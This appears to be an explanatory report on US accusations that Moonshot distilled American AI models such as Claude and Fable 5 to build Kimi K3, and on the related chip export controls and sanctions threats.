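Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, before K3 was public. On February 23, it accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). That total covers all three companies, so it doesn't show Moonshot's share. Anthropic has made similar accusations against Alibaba, according to Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

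After K3 came out, the White House made a more specific charge. Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had "developed a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale, according to Lawfare. The administration said Moonshot had copied Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks", or traces of American models' output, in many Chinese models, according to MeriTalk.

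Some of the public evidence fits the accusation. Ji and Pedone note that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude. That suggests its training data included Claude's answers, but these are common online, so it doesn't prove a deliberate campaign. K3's weakness at hacking could be another clue, because Fable 5 refuses many cybersecurity requests and Moonshot would have had little to copy. But a researcher whom thezvi quotes thought weaker reasoning was the more likely explanation.

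OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had used GPT outputs in this way. In a February memo to a congressional committee, however, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, according to Asia Times (2026).

The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. The model was public for only 18 of the 37 days before K3's launch, because Anthropic had to withdraw it for the other 19. Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before Fable 5 came out. It could still have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages, and it had much longer to collect answers from older Claude models.

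The Chinese government called the accusations "groundless". On July 27, its Ministry of Commerce argued that they lacked evidence and that the short interval between American and Chinese releases counted against them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The interval makes it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5's answers, but it doesn't rule out some copying late in development.

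The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying American companies distil Chinese models too. It was right about the technique, as Thinking Machines had trained a model partly on Kimi K2.5's output. But Thinking Machines had permission, because Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to use and build on, while Anthropic's complaint was about fake accounts that broke its terms.

There is also good evidence for Moonshot's own engineering. A model's answers don't reveal its internal design, so distillation can't explain Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot published about seven months before Fable 5's release. Steve Hou of the research firm Silicon Data told Ji and Pedone that K3 had "genuine algorithmic innovations". Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told them that developers use distillation only for a short part of training and that concerns about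 it were largely overblown. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, gave most of the credit to talent, infrastructure and resources.

The most convincing explanation combines the two. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3 was about eight months behind in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In thezvi's view, K3 was closer in the later stages, partly because of distillation. K3 is also much larger than earlier Chinese models, which would have improved it even without distillation. Moonshot's mention of better "data recipes" doesn't settle where all the data came from.

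### Which chips did Moonshot use?

Axios reported that Chinese companies had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through large smuggling networks. According to Noqta (2026), a small technology site, Moonshot was accused of using Nvidia GB300 chips, which the United States bans from export to China, including some in servers in Thailand. Using servers in Thailand is different from smuggling chips into China, though either could help a company get around the restrictions.

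The day after K3's launch, Newsday noted that Moonshot hadn't disclosed the hardware behind the model and that it was a partner of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. The hardware matters because DW and others claimed that K3 rivalled Claude with far less computing power. If Moonshot had access to many of Nvidia's best chips, K3 would be weaker evidence that Chinese companies can keep up without them. Such access would also suggest that the export controls were leaking.

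### The threat of sanctions

In June, before K3's release, a panel of US government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). American suppliers need a government licence to sell restricted goods or technology to companies on that list.

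In the week after K3's launch, Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese companies that carried out large, covert distillation campaigns. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration distinguished these campaigns from ordinary distillation and open-weight models, which it said it supported. That distinction would let it punish particular companies without banning open-weight models, which many American businesses used. China's commerce ministry said nearly 200 American startups had asked the administration not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and promised to take "all measures necessary" if the United States acted.

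The threats had less force once Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. The government could still restrict Moonshot's business or forbid American companies to use the model, but it couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded. Moonshot also kept selling to foreign customers. In October it priced K3.1 Pro in US dollars, and Willison tested the model through the company's API the same day.

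That month, China's commerce ministry announced that it would tighten the country's own export rules by adding 40 items in AI, biotechnology and solar power to the list of items that exporters must register before selling abroad, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

In November, the US Commerce Department put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reported that the department listed them because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. In the rule, the department didn't claim that any of them had done so, and neither Moonshot nor Alibaba was among the seven.
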